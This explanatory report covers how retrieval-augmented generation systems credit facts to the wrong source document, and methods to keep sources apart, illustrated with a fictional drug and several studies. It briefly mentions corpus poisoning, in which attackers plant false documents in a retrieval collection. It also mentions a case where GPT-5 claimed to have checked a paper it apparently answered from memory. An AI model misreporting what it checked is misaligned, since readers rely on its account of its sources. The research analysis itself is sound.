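# Cross-document misattribution in retrieval-augmented generation, and methods that keep sources apart

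## What the error is and where it enters a retrieval system

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model to answer questions in two steps. Software first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. The model then receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer from the passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted models to draw on knowledge that people could inspect and replace without retraining the model.

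Cross-document misattribution occurs when an answer credits one document with information that came from another. A retrieval-augmented generation system can make this error whenever its collection holds more than one document.

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A hospital's RAG system holds two abstracts about tavoridine, a fictional drug for high blood pressure. In paper A, patients took 10 mg a day, and their systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 4 mmHg. In paper B, patients took 40 mg a day, and it fell by 11 mmHg. A doctor asks how much tavoridine lowered blood pressure in paper A, and the system replies that the fall in paper A was 11 mmHg. The figure is correct, but it comes from paper B. A doctor who believes the reply will expect 10 mg a day to lower blood pressure as much as 40 mg did.

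### From a file to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to index and retrieve by themselves. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, which covers the company's search service for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens of overlap between consecutive chunks. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.

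A passage can lose its identity when a document is split into chunks. If a 200-word abstract is cut in half, the title and dose may land in one chunk and the result in the other, which then reads only "the drug lowered systolic pressure by 11 mmHg". Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, found a similar problem in a system they built to resemble those that companies run. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer because it used the phrase "the country", whose meaning was clear only from the rest of the article.

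Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. (OpenAI's *file search* tool uses 256 numbers per chunk by default.) The model also turns each incoming question into a vector, and the search ranks chunks by how closely their vectors match the question's in direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question vector q and the chunk vector d, q·d / (|q| |d|), which equals 1 when the directions are the same. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% on meaning and 0% on shared keywords, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28% on meaning and 40% on keywords.

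That tolerance for different wording makes searching by meaning useful, but it is a problem for the doctor's question. The two tavoridine abstracts share a topic, a design and most of their vocabulary, so their vectors will be close together, and a "10" in place of a "40" may barely change them. Many systems add a keyword search and then a reranker, a second model that rescores each candidate passage together with the question. OpenAI's file search tool does both. Neither step helps much when the chunk doesn't contain the name of its paper.

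The best-ranked chunks then go into the prompt, usually one after another, together with the instructions and the question. Google describes the same sequence for its File Search product, which chunks, embeds and indexes files, searches them, and passes the results to the model as context. In OpenAI's service, each search result includes the name of the file it came from, but the developer who builds the prompt decides whether to pass that name to the model. The model, called the reader, processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes the answer one token at a time.

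The last step is the citation. In the simplest arrangement, the instructions tell the model to put a number in square brackets after each claim. Anthropic's *Citations* guide describes a stricter method, in which the service splits each document into sentences, the model points to sentences as support for a claim, and the software returns the document's number and the exact range of characters. Developers can also attach a title and notes to a document, which the model receives but cannot cite from. This method ensures that the quoted text appears in the cited document, so an invented quotation is hard to produce, but the text may still not support the claim.

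### How one document affects the encoding of the next

The two abstracts are separate database records until the system puts them in the prompt. The reader model then processes them as a single sequence of tokens. In the standard architecture, only headings in the text, if there are any, mark where one paper ends and the next begins.

That architecture is the transformer, which dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer keeps a vector for every token and updates it, layer after layer, with information from other tokens. The operation that moves the information is attention. For each token the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, describes their roles in nearly everyday terms. The query specifies what information the token needs, the key identifies a possible source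 of it, and the value is the information that passes across. In one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key, giving a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores on a similar scale whatever the value of d. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives every token a weighted average of the values.

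The remaining term, M, is the mask, a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. The entry is 0 where the first token may attend to the second and −∞ where it may not. Adding 0 leaves the pair's score unchanged, while adding −∞ reduces its weight to 0, because e to the power of −∞ is 0. For example, if the middle token of a three-token text has scores of 2 with the token before it, 1 with itself and 3 with the token after it, the weights without a mask are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so most of the information comes from the later token. If the mask adds −∞ to the last score, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

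Models that write from left to right use a causal mask, which has −∞ for every pair of tokens in which the second comes later in the text than the first. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The mask keeps the model from seeing the next word while it learns to predict it, and this purpose is unrelated to documents.

When the two abstracts are in the same prompt and paper A comes first, the "11" token in paper B can attend to every word of paper A, including "10 mg" and "4 mmHg". The first layer mixes a little information from paper A into that token's vector, and the second layer starts from the mixed vector. Paper A's tokens receive nothing from paper B because they come first. If the order is swapped, the mixing runs the other way. The model's encoding of an abstract therefore depends on the text that precedes it.

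Engineers know this effect mainly as an obstacle to speed. Encoding popular chunks once and reusing the stored result would take much less computation. But Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *CacheSmith* that the stored version includes none of the chunk's attention to its neighbours in the current prompt. Models then do poorly on questions whose answers draw on several chunks, so attention between documents is useful. A doctor who wants to know whether the higher dose worked better needs a model that can relate one abstract to the other.

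Information from the documents can also mix when the model writes the answer. The answer comes after both abstracts, so its tokens can attend to everything in them. When the model is about to write the number, "4" and "11" are both available, each surrounded by words like "tavoridine", "systolic" and "lowered". The choice should depend on a link back to the words "paper A", but those may be a hundred tokens earlier or missing from the chunk. The formula shows that information can pass from one document to another in these ways, but experiments are needed to measure how often this leads to a wrong number.

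### Three ways to the same wrong answer

At least three different failures could credit paper A with the 11 mmHg.

The first is *wrong-document retrieval*, in which the search returns a similar document instead of the one the doctor asked about. The chunk with paper B's result outranks the chunk with paper A's, perhaps because chunking separated paper A's title from its numbers. The reader then receives a question about paper A and a passage in which the drug lowers pressure by 11 mmHg, and it attributes that result to paper A. The reader arguably should not have done so, since nothing ties the passage to paper A, but it could not have given the right number because the search did not return it.

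In *wrong-document use*, the search retrieves the abstract of the correct paper, A, but the model answers from the abstract of paper B, which is also in the prompt. Researchers call paper B a distractor, a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer to the question.

In a *wrong-source citation*, the claim is correct but the citation points to the wrong paper. Suppose the doctor instead asks what tavoridine does to blood pressure, without naming a paper. The system answers that 40 mg a day lowers it by 11 mmHg and cites paper A, when paper B is the one that supports the claim. If the doctor trusts the citation, they will form the same false belief as before, that paper A found the larger effect.

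A model can get a fact right and its source wrong because the citation need not come from the same computation as the fact. To find which parts of a model control the decision to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, swapped internal activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, and it could run in parallel with producing the answer. Most of their tests had a single document in the prompt, so applying the result to several documents is an extrapolation, but matching names would not help tell the two tavoridine abstracts apart, since both contain the name.

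Van Dort and Heuss also distinguish two standards for citations that people often confuse. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used that source to produce it. Citing paper B for the 11 mmHg figure would be correct even if the model got the number from somewhere else. A wrong-source citation fails the correctness standard, which is the easier one to meet.

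The answer alone often doesn't show which failure occurred. A record of the prompt helps, because the search failed if paper A's result never reached the reader, and otherwise the reader failed. Distinguishing wrong-document use from wrong-source citation also requires the question. The answer "Tavoridine lowered systolic pressure by 11 mmHg", with a marker for paper A, is wrong if the question was about paper A, but if the question was about the drug, the answer is right and only the citation is wrong. These distinctions matter because the failures have different remedies. For example, a better search engine doesn't help a reader that already has both abstracts and takes the number from the wrong one.

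### Errors that look similar

If the system had answered 15 mmHg, which appears in neither abstract, it would have invented the figure. Leung and colleagues classify this error as "fabricated content". In their example, a model summarising a patient's medical history added Parkinson's disease, which was not in the retrieved records.

The model might also have answered with a figure from an older tavoridine trial in its training data. Leung and colleagues call this "parametric overreliance", after the parameters in which a model stores what it has learned. Such memory can be strong even in small models. Lewis and colleagues tested a system whose reader had only 400 million parameters. It correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in one test set for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Keeping documents apart in the prompt does not prevent these errors.

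If paper B was in the training data, the model could attribute paper B's figure of 11 mmHg to paper A even when paper B isn't in the prompt. The answer would look exactly like wrong-document use. To show that the documents in the prompt caused the error, researchers therefore have to rule out memory, for instance by using facts invented for the experiment.

Real disagreement between sources is different from misattribution. Papers A and B don't disagree, since they tested different doses. If both had tested 10 mg and found 4 and 11 mmHg, an answer that attributed each figure to the right paper would contain no error. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark that pairs medical questions with sets of abstracts, scores a model's ability to recognise a conflict separately from its ability to answer the question. Misattribution can interfere with both. In the 10 mg example, crediting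 paper B's 11 mmHg to paper A would make two trials with different results appear to agree.

This classification is not yet standard. Leung and colleagues list sixteen types of RAG error by the stage that causes them, and cross-document misattribution isn't one of them. Their nearest entry is "misinterpretation"; in their example, the model wrongly combined facts about two defendants from separate court judgments. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, list six types. The closest is "context inconsistency", in which the answer contradicts the references, often because the model has matched parts of the answer to the wrong ones. Scientists who check answers about their own papers use the term "source confusion". Anyone who wants to know how often the error happens has to extract the figures from results reported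 under labels like these.

### Why a common check lets it through

Automatic checks on RAG answers mostly look for support. *Ragas* (2023), a set of scores for such systems, includes one named faithfulness. A language model breaks the answer into separate statements and then judges, for each one, whether the retrieved context supports it. The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number with support. The context here is everything the search returned, in one pool. That makes this a *source-blind check*: it tests whether a claim has support anywhere in the evidence.

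The doctor's answer contains one statement, that tavoridine lowered systolic pressure by 11 mmHg. That figure appears in paper B, which is in the pool, so F = 1/1, a perfect score. A *source-aware check* tests the same statement against the document that the answer credits, paper A. The figure in paper A is 4 mmHg, so the score is 0/1.

Whether a judge catches the error depends largely on how the answer is split into statements. If a statement keeps the words "paper A found", and the chunks in the pool still carry their titles, a careful judge may spot the mismatch. But suppose the answer reads "patients in paper A took 10 mg a day and their pressure fell by 11 mmHg". If this is split into one statement about the dose and another about the effect, both pass, because paper A supports the first and paper B supports the second, although no trial found that combination.

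All three failures get past a check against pooled sources in this way. After wrong-document retrieval, the pool may contain only paper B, and the false answer matches it perfectly. With wrong-source citation, the claim is true, so the check has even less to catch. Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) call the error "cross-source conflation" in *ProvenanceGuard* and give a clinical example. An answer credits a patient's chart with the finding that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths, but the finding comes from the abstract of a clinical trial. When the chart and the abstract are pooled, the check finds support for the claim.

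### Where isolation can act

Source isolation is any method that limits which documents can influence one another or a given part of the answer. A system can apply it at four points in the pipeline.

At the search step, a filter can exclude documents before the software compares any vectors. For example, OpenAI's service lets developers restrict a search by file name or date. A filter for paper A would keep paper B out of the results and therefore out of the prompt, preventing both wrong-document retrieval and wrong-document use. But something must first work out which paper the question is about, and a question about the drug in general, or one comparing the two doses, has no single right paper to filter for.

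A document mask isolates documents during encoding by setting M to −∞ wherever two tokens belong to different retrieved documents, so the model encodes paper B as if paper A weren't there. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) uses such a mask against false documents that an attacker has planted in the collection. The tokens of the question and the answer still attend to everything, so the 11 mmHg stays available when the model writes its number, but its encoding contains nothing from paper A.

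A system can also keep sources apart at the answering step by running the reader once per document. A run that contains only paper A doesn't include the 11 mmHg figure, and the software can label the result "paper A" itself instead of relying on the model to remember the source. The original 2020 system did something close to this. Its generator took each passage separately with the question, and the system then combined the predictions. The standard practice now is to put all the passages into one prompt, which removes that separation. Separate runs take more computation, and if the question needs more than one document, the partial answers still have to be combined at some point.

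The last step is checking the finished answer. A source-aware check can in principle catch all three failures, and it also works with commercial systems because it needs no access to the inside of the model. It only detects errors, so someone still has to repair or discard what it rejects. It also depends on records kept earlier in the pipeline. If the software dropped the file names when it built the prompt and kept no other record of them, the passages from paper A can't be identified, and the check has nothing to compare a claim attributed to paper A with.

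## Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Someone who had written both tavoridine papers would see at once that the 11 mmHg came from paper B. Authors can make a source-aware check from memory, so they are well placed to notice errors that pooled checks miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a RAG system about their own papers and identify errors in its answers.

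The team, from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center, worked in two phases. In the first, two of its scientists wrote 68 questions, 28 about five papers on aeroacoustics (noise made by moving air) and 40 about four papers on inspecting materials without damaging them. Only 11 questions needed more than one paper to answer. The two scientists wrote feedback on every answer, and the team sorted the problems into a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories.

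Ten other Langley scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tried out the schema. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions: three about each paper and three that covered all of them. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and commented aloud. Afterwards they reviewed the answers again using an inventory of more than 30 questions drawn from the schema, such as whether the answer credits information to the correct paper. Comparing the two rounds shows which errors experts notice only when prompted.

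### A system that labelled every sentence

The system indexed single sentences instead of longer chunks. It retrieved the sentences closest in meaning to the question, then added key phrases from the best matches to the question and searched again, collecting up to 60 sentences in total. If a question covered several papers, the search divided its results evenly among them. Every sentence went into the prompt with its paper's title, its section heading and an ID number. The model had instructions to note the paper and section each piece of information came from, and to check its references before answering. In the tavoridine example, the sentence containing the 11 mmHg figure would have reached the model with paper B's title attached.

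The reader was Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose it because it runs on local hardware, which some laboratories need for security reasons. It was much smaller than the leading commercial models even at release, and it is now very old. The study is therefore a good guide to the kinds of mix-up that can happen, but not to how often a current model makes them.

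### How the papers got mixed up

Three entries in the schema concern content and sources that don't match.

*Source confusion* is the error in the tavoridine example. In one case the system had four papers and described "a central theme in all three papers", but the content it was describing appeared only in the fourth.

In *reference confusion*, the answer attaches the wrong reference to a piece of content. When an expert asked about modelling approaches in three papers, the system kept pairing the papers' years with the wrong content. The expert thought it was "struggling to correctly keep track of which citation is which". Reference confusion resembles wrong-source citation but is broader, because the corresponding inventory question also covers an answer that cites one table and describes another from the same paper.

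In a *document linking failure*, an answer combines evidence from several papers in a way that leaves the reader unable to tell which paper supports which statement. For example, an answer about tavoridine might read "trials found falls of 4 and 11 mmHg", which is true but doesn't help the reader choose a dose.

The table gives the number of scientists, out of ten, who pointed out each of these errors, along with two others that matter below.

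| Error | Unprompted | With the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Reference confusion | 4 | 0 |
| Document linking failure | 2 | 1 |
| Source confusion | 3 | 2 |
| Disjointed response | 8 | 1 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

These are counts of people, so they don't give an error rate per answer, and they can't be added up because the same scientist may appear in several rows. Depending on the overlap, between four and nine of the ten scientists noticed at least one of the three mix-ups unprompted. All ten complained unprompted that the system had misinterpreted a paper, yet the figure for that error with the inventory is zero, so the right-hand column seems to include only problems first noticed with the inventory. The inventory also had no separate question about document linking failure, which may have lowered the count for that error.

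Labelling every sentence with its paper's title did not prevent the error. This is probably the study's most useful finding for developers, since passing file names to the model is the easiest remedy and the one they would try first. It also suggests that the reader model caused at least some of the mix-ups, because the search had supplied sentences from each paper with their titles. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues don't trace each mix-up to its prompt, so the search may have contributed to some of them. They also didn't run the system without labels, so the labels may still have made mix-ups rarer.

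Eight of the ten scientists said, without prompting, that answers were disjointed, which was more than had complained about the system mixing papers up. In the first phase, for example, a question asked how a research topic had developed over several papers, and the system described each paper in isolation. The complaint also covered answers about a single paper, such as one whose second paragraph had little connection to its first. The same system thus mixed papers up and failed to relate them to one another, so source isolation methods that address the first problem could make the second worse.

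### What other readers would miss

The scientists were much worse at noticing false citation details than at noticing mixed-up findings. In the first phase, the system invented journal names and identifiers, and cited page 13 of a ten-page article. In the second phase, only one scientist noticed a false detail unprompted, by chance, because the system got that scientist's name wrong. With the inventory, the number rose to eight according to the study's table, although its text lists only five.

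Invented details, such as wrong page numbers, are a different error from misattribution. A finding credited to the wrong paper contradicts something the author remembers, but a wrong page number usually doesn't. A doctor who has read neither tavoridine paper has no such memory to check the 11 mmHg against, and could find the error only by opening paper A. This is an inference, because the study had no comparison group of scientists reading about other people's papers. Experiments with ordinary readers suggest that many would not open the paper.

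In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions in March 2024. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links the software picked at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but they trusted those with relevant citations most. They checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Checking meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address, so the share who read the source must have been lower.

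In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Reference links raised trust in the answers, and their validity made no difference. A misattributed citation should be harder to spot than a random or broken link, since it leads to a real paper on the right subject.

A reader who clicks a link and finds a relevant page may assume too early that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with links. The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages. Every provider's models scored lowest on the third measure, whether the cited page supported the claim, and this score fell as the agents searched more.

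In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Adding source icons did not significantly raise trust. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Trust fell sharply only after the researchers told participants that an answer was wrong. In their separate survey of 1,000 people who use AI, nearly all said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 said they always did.

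Showing readers the evidence may not solve this. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer to evidence in the papers. The interface made people more cautious, but they kept using the model's text because the alternative was mentally tiring.

### Quotations checked against one paper

Software can check far more answers than ten scientists can. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers in eight fields. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions. Some ask for a single fact, such as the sample size, and some ask for an account of a theme or method. Others require the model to combine information from distant sections of a paper. The rest contain a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a trial that had none.

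The system under test must support each claim with a quotation from the paper. Software then searches the paper's text for it, after correcting for stray spaces, broken words and other noise from the PDF. Imran and Solanky decided against comparing embeddings because an invented quotation on the right topic would have an embedding close to that of a real passage.

Eight models answered the same 100 questions. The share of quoted passages that the software could find ranged from 70.0% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 84.5% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Two larger models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 83.4% and 80.9%. On questions that required several sections of a paper, the share ranged from 44.4% to 82.1%.

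The answers themselves did much better. A Gemini model graded their factual accuracy, with averages from 4.75 to 5 out of 5. Models apparently often give a correct answer with a quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the paper. The gap between answers and quotations may be smaller than it looks, since the software counts a faithful paraphrase as a failure. The grader also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the questions and expected answers, and no outside experts have validated a sample of them.

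None of these figures measures cross-document misattribution, because each question concerns one paper and the system searches only that paper. The method could still be used with several papers. The software compares a quotation with the paper cited for it, so with both tavoridine abstracts available, it would reject a sentence from paper B credited to paper A. Like Anthropic's citation method, it would still accept a genuine sentence from paper A placed beside the claim of an 11 mmHg fall. Imran and Solanky plan a version with questions that span several papers.

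### Assistants that search the web

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested three models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through their public websites with web search on. The benchmark has 840 test cases: 300 requests for bibliographic entries, 140 for specified items from a paper, 100 for papers on a topic, and 300 for a judgement on whether given papers support given claims. The researchers typed the queries by hand, and human annotators compared the responses with the correct answers.

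The clearest misattributions came when the assistant had to copy items from a single paper. Given the paper's title and link, it had to return the last sentence of the introduction, the numbers of figures and tables, and the captions of a figure and a table. A response failed if any item was wrong, and failure rates ran from 72% to 91%. The main error was returning text from the paper's abstract instead of its introduction. The wrong captions, however, did not appear in the paper at all. Wu and colleagues traced them to related web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased a caption, which the assistant presented as the paper's own wording. They give no separate count of these cases.

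In one of their examples, they asked GPT-5 how many tables the conference version of *Attention Is All You Need* has. It replied that it had checked that version and found four, and it gave the fourth one's caption. The conference version has three tables, and the one GPT-5 described is in the preprint. Wu and colleagues found that for well-known papers the models tended to repeat a fixed answer whatever the search returned, so the extra table may have come from the model's memory and not from a retrieved page.

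When users requested bibliographic entries, 2% to 9% of responses failed with three papers per request, and 48% to 98% failed with ten. GPT-5 often refused to answer. Gemini always returned the requested number of entries, but 35% of its responses to ten-paper requests gave an identifier that belonged to a different paper. Such an identifier leads the reader to a real but wrong document, as a wrong-source citation does. The cause seems to be different, though, because Wu and colleagues describe these identifiers as fabricated, not copied from another paper in the request.

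The claim-checking task gives some evidence about causes. When the assistants had links to three papers and a claim about each, they failed on 12% to 18% of requests. The same models failed on 1% to 3% when the researchers supplied the papers' full text through the API. ChatGPT's list of sources showed that the web version had retrieved far more pages than the user had linked to. These extra documents may have caused errors, in which case restricting the search would help. But the web assistants also tended to stop at the abstract, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra documents from that of missing text.

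With ten papers per request, failure rates on this task rose to between 54% and 72%. Part of the rise is expected with more papers, because a single wrong verdict fails the whole request. But if GPT-5's verdicts had failed independently at the rate implied by the three-paper test, about 35% of its ten-paper requests would have failed, rather than the actual 72%. Each verdict therefore seems to become less reliable as papers are added, although these failures include refusals and papers that the assistant said it could not find. Wu and colleagues advise users to isolate sources manually by asking about one paper at a time.

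The remaining task was finding papers on a topic, and the assistants missed more than 60% of the relevant ones. This is a failure of search, so the task has little bearing on misattribution.

Wu and colleagues repeated the copying task with agents that could run several searches before answering, and accuracy depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o got 39% to 51% of the responses right, depending on its search tools and settings, while GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, got 88% to 92%. Another 7% to 9% of GPT-5's responses contained errors, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many of these came from another document.

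## Treasury statements: the right record is found and another is used

One way to measure how many errors similar documents cause is to give a model the right document alone, then add similar ones and count the additional wrong answers. Seekr, a company that sells AI systems, did this with US Treasury financial statements and published the results in November 2026. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports them.

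The company asked two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, 80 questions. Treasury statements suit the test because they are public, so anyone can check the answers, and because statements from different years closely resemble one another. Many organisations hold similar sets of records, such as quarterly filings or successive versions of a contract.

Each model answered under three conditions: with the correct statement alone, with the correct statement alongside similar ones from other years, and with whatever a search across all the statements returned. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

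| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 76 of 80 right (95.0%) | 74 of 80 right (92.5%) |
| The correct statement and similar ones | 68 of 80 right (85.0%) | 70 of 80 right (87.5%) |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

The bottom row has no counts because its percentages exclude unanswered questions, and Sugue doesn't report how many there were. Assuming one answer per question, both models must have skipped some, since no whole number of correct answers out of 80 gives 37.1% or 30.4%. Llama's score fits 26 correct answers out of 70, for example, but also 13 out of 35, so it could have answered as many as 33% or as few as 16% of all 80 questions correctly.

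When similar statements were added, Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen gave four fewer. These drops are the study's only evidence from accuracy that a model can have the right document and still go wrong because of the other documents. If the extra statements made no difference, a question whose result changed would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Four changes all in the same direction would then happen one time in eight, so Qwen's loss proves little by itself. Eight in the same direction would happen one time in 128, which is much stronger evidence. But eight is Llama's net loss, and more answers may have changed. If 11 got worse and three got better, a result at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

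The effect is plausible, and both models' scores changed in the same direction, but its size is very uncertain. The extra statements also made the prompt longer, so separating the effect of length from that of similarity would require a control with unrelated text. Both models date from late 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would make this mistake.

Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells to government agencies, defence organisations and companies in regulated industries, and one of its products traces answers to their sources. Ben Faircloth, Seekr's head of AI strategy and research, concludes in his study that accuracy scores can't reveal whether a model used the wrong source. His argument still holds for any test that only marks answers right or wrong.

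### How much the search lost

The drop was much larger when the software had to find the statement itself. According to a note in the study, which Sugue cites, most of that gap came from the search selecting the wrong record, which is wrong-document retrieval. The eight and four lost answers may instead be cases of wrong-document use.

By a rough calculation, the search caused far more of the wrong answers than the reader did. This assumes that Llama answered correctly 85% of the time when the search returned the right statement, as it did when Seekr supplied the similar statements directly, and never answered correctly without the right statement. Llama's 37.1% accuracy would then mean that the search found the right statement for about 44% of the answered questions (37.1 / 85 ≈ 0.44). Out of every 100 answers, about 56 would be wrong because the search missed the right statement, and 7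 would be wrong even though Llama had it. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 65 and 4.

These figures depend on assumptions that may be wrong. The search may have returned more or fewer similar statements than Seekr put into the prompt by hand. A model might also give the right figure without the right statement, either from memory or from a later statement that repeats it. In that case, the search found the right statement even less often than the calculation implies.

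Still, search is fairly clearly the first thing to fix for a collection like this one. On the same assumptions, a perfect search would raise Llama's score from 37% to 85%, whereas a perfect reader with the existing search would raise it only to 44%. Developers would do best to start by selecting the right year's document before looking for a passage in it. Isolating documents inside the reader would then help with only some of the remaining errors, since Llama got four questions wrong even when it had only one statement to read.

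When a search fails, the reader model is still partly responsible for a wrong answer. A model that receives the 2019 statement and a question about 2021 could decline to answer, and the models apparently did decline some questions. But most of the answers they gave in this condition were wrong. Accuracy on answered questions alone doesn't show how often declining would have been better.

### Which document did the wrong number come from?

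Seekr says that the models sometimes answered from another year's statement even when the correct one was in their context. One way to check this is to look up each wrong figure in the other statements. If a model answers a question about 2021 with the figure for 2020, the 2020 statement looks like the source.

Financial statements usually print the previous year's figures beside the current year's, so the 2020 figure also appears in the 2021 statement. A model that gives the 2020 figure when asked for 2021 may have read the wrong column of the right document. That would not be wrong-document use, and keeping the documents apart would not prevent it. Treasury records also repeat figures in other ways. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests ten AI agents on scanned Treasury volumes. Its instructions specify which revision to use when several documents report the same metric, and warn the agents not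 to settle for the first matching value.

*GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) sets out the general form of this problem for facts set by rules, such as the income limit for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The correct limit depends on the state, the date and how officials define it. Feng therefore indexes each rule by quantity q, jurisdiction j, time t and definition d, and writes G(q, j, t, d) for the value the rule sets.

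Suppose a question asks for the value at (Q, J, T, D), and a model gives a wrong answer, A. The evaluator has a list, R, of documented rules. The *match set*, M, contains every rule on that list, other than the one in the question, whose value equals the answer:

M = {(q, j, t, d) ∈ R : (q, j, t, d) ≠ (Q, J, T, D) and G(q, j, t, d) = A}

Feng's main example is a question about how much income parents in Oklahoma could have in July 2025 and still qualify for Medicaid. Claude Sonnet 5.5 put the limit at 41% of the federal poverty level. That was wrong for Oklahoma, but it was Iowa's limit at the time, and it had been Oklahoma's limit in 2018 and, under a different convention for counting income, in 2022. Because the figure exactly matches records from both states, an evaluator looking for confusion between states would attribute the error to Iowa's record, while one looking for outdated answers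 would attribute it to an old Oklahoma record.

A short proof in Feng shows that when a wrong answer matches two rules from different sources, the number alone cannot identify which source the model used. Suppose the model used either the Iowa record or the old Oklahoma record. Both contain 41%, so the answer is the same in either case, as are the question and the evaluator's list. A procedure that works only from these three inputs must therefore return the same result in both cases. If it names a single source, it is wrong in one of them.

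The same applies to tavoridine. If a third abstract, paper C, also reported a fall of 11 mmHg, the doctor's wrong answer would match both B and C, and a reader could not tell from the number alone which paper the model had taken it from.

The result is, as Feng says, an elementary consequence of the definitions. How much it matters in practice depends on how often sources share a value. Medicaid limits often coincide because they are whole percentages and there are 50 other jurisdictions to match, each with two ways of stating its limit. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 305% for Massachusetts's limit in pregnancy, which is the limit in both Missouri and West Virginia. The right answer was 205%, so a one-digit error would also explain it. A long dollar amount from a Treasury statement is much less likely to match another year's figure by accident. The main difficulty with those statements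 is that the same figure appears in more than one place.

Feng's *FENG value* corrects for accidental matches. Let W be the number of wrong answers and O the number that match only one kind of error, such as another state's limit. The evaluator then replaces each wrong answer with slightly higher and lower numbers and works out N, the number of such matches to expect from them. The value is

(O − N) / (W − N)

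It equals 1 if every wrong answer matches, and 0 if wrong answers match no more often than nearby numbers do. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68 wrong answers on Medicaid, of which 47 matched only other states. The model's published value of 0.50 implies that nearby numbers would have matched in about 26 cases, because (47 − 26) / (68 − 26) = 0.50. Chance alone would therefore produce more than half of the apparent confusions between states.

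### The evaluator's list changes the diagnosis

The match set also depends on which records the evaluator includes. Feng had nine models answer the Medicaid questions from memory, and they gave 981 wrong answers that stayed the same when Feng asked again. With only other states' current limits on the list, 58.6% of these answers matched another state and nothing else. After Feng added federal thresholds and the asked state's own older limits and related figures, the share fell to 33.1% for the same answers.

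Any longer list would lower that share somewhat, because it offers more chances for a second match. To measure this, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share fell by 15.1 percentage points with the shuffled answers and by 25.5 with the real ones. The extra 10.3 points suggest that some wrong answers had a real connection to the asked state's own records, though nobody can say which. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for most of the effect.

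Feng also tested the method on answers whose source was known. Seven open-weight models received a reference entry before each question, containing either another state's current limit or the 2018 limit for the state in question. The models repeated the planted value in 1,206 of 1,337 answers. When the value came from 2018 and the list held only other states' current limits, half of the answers matched one of those limits by coincidence and so looked like confusion with another state. The rest matched nothing. After Feng added the old limits to the list, the true source was always among the matches, but only about half of the answers matched only an outdated value.

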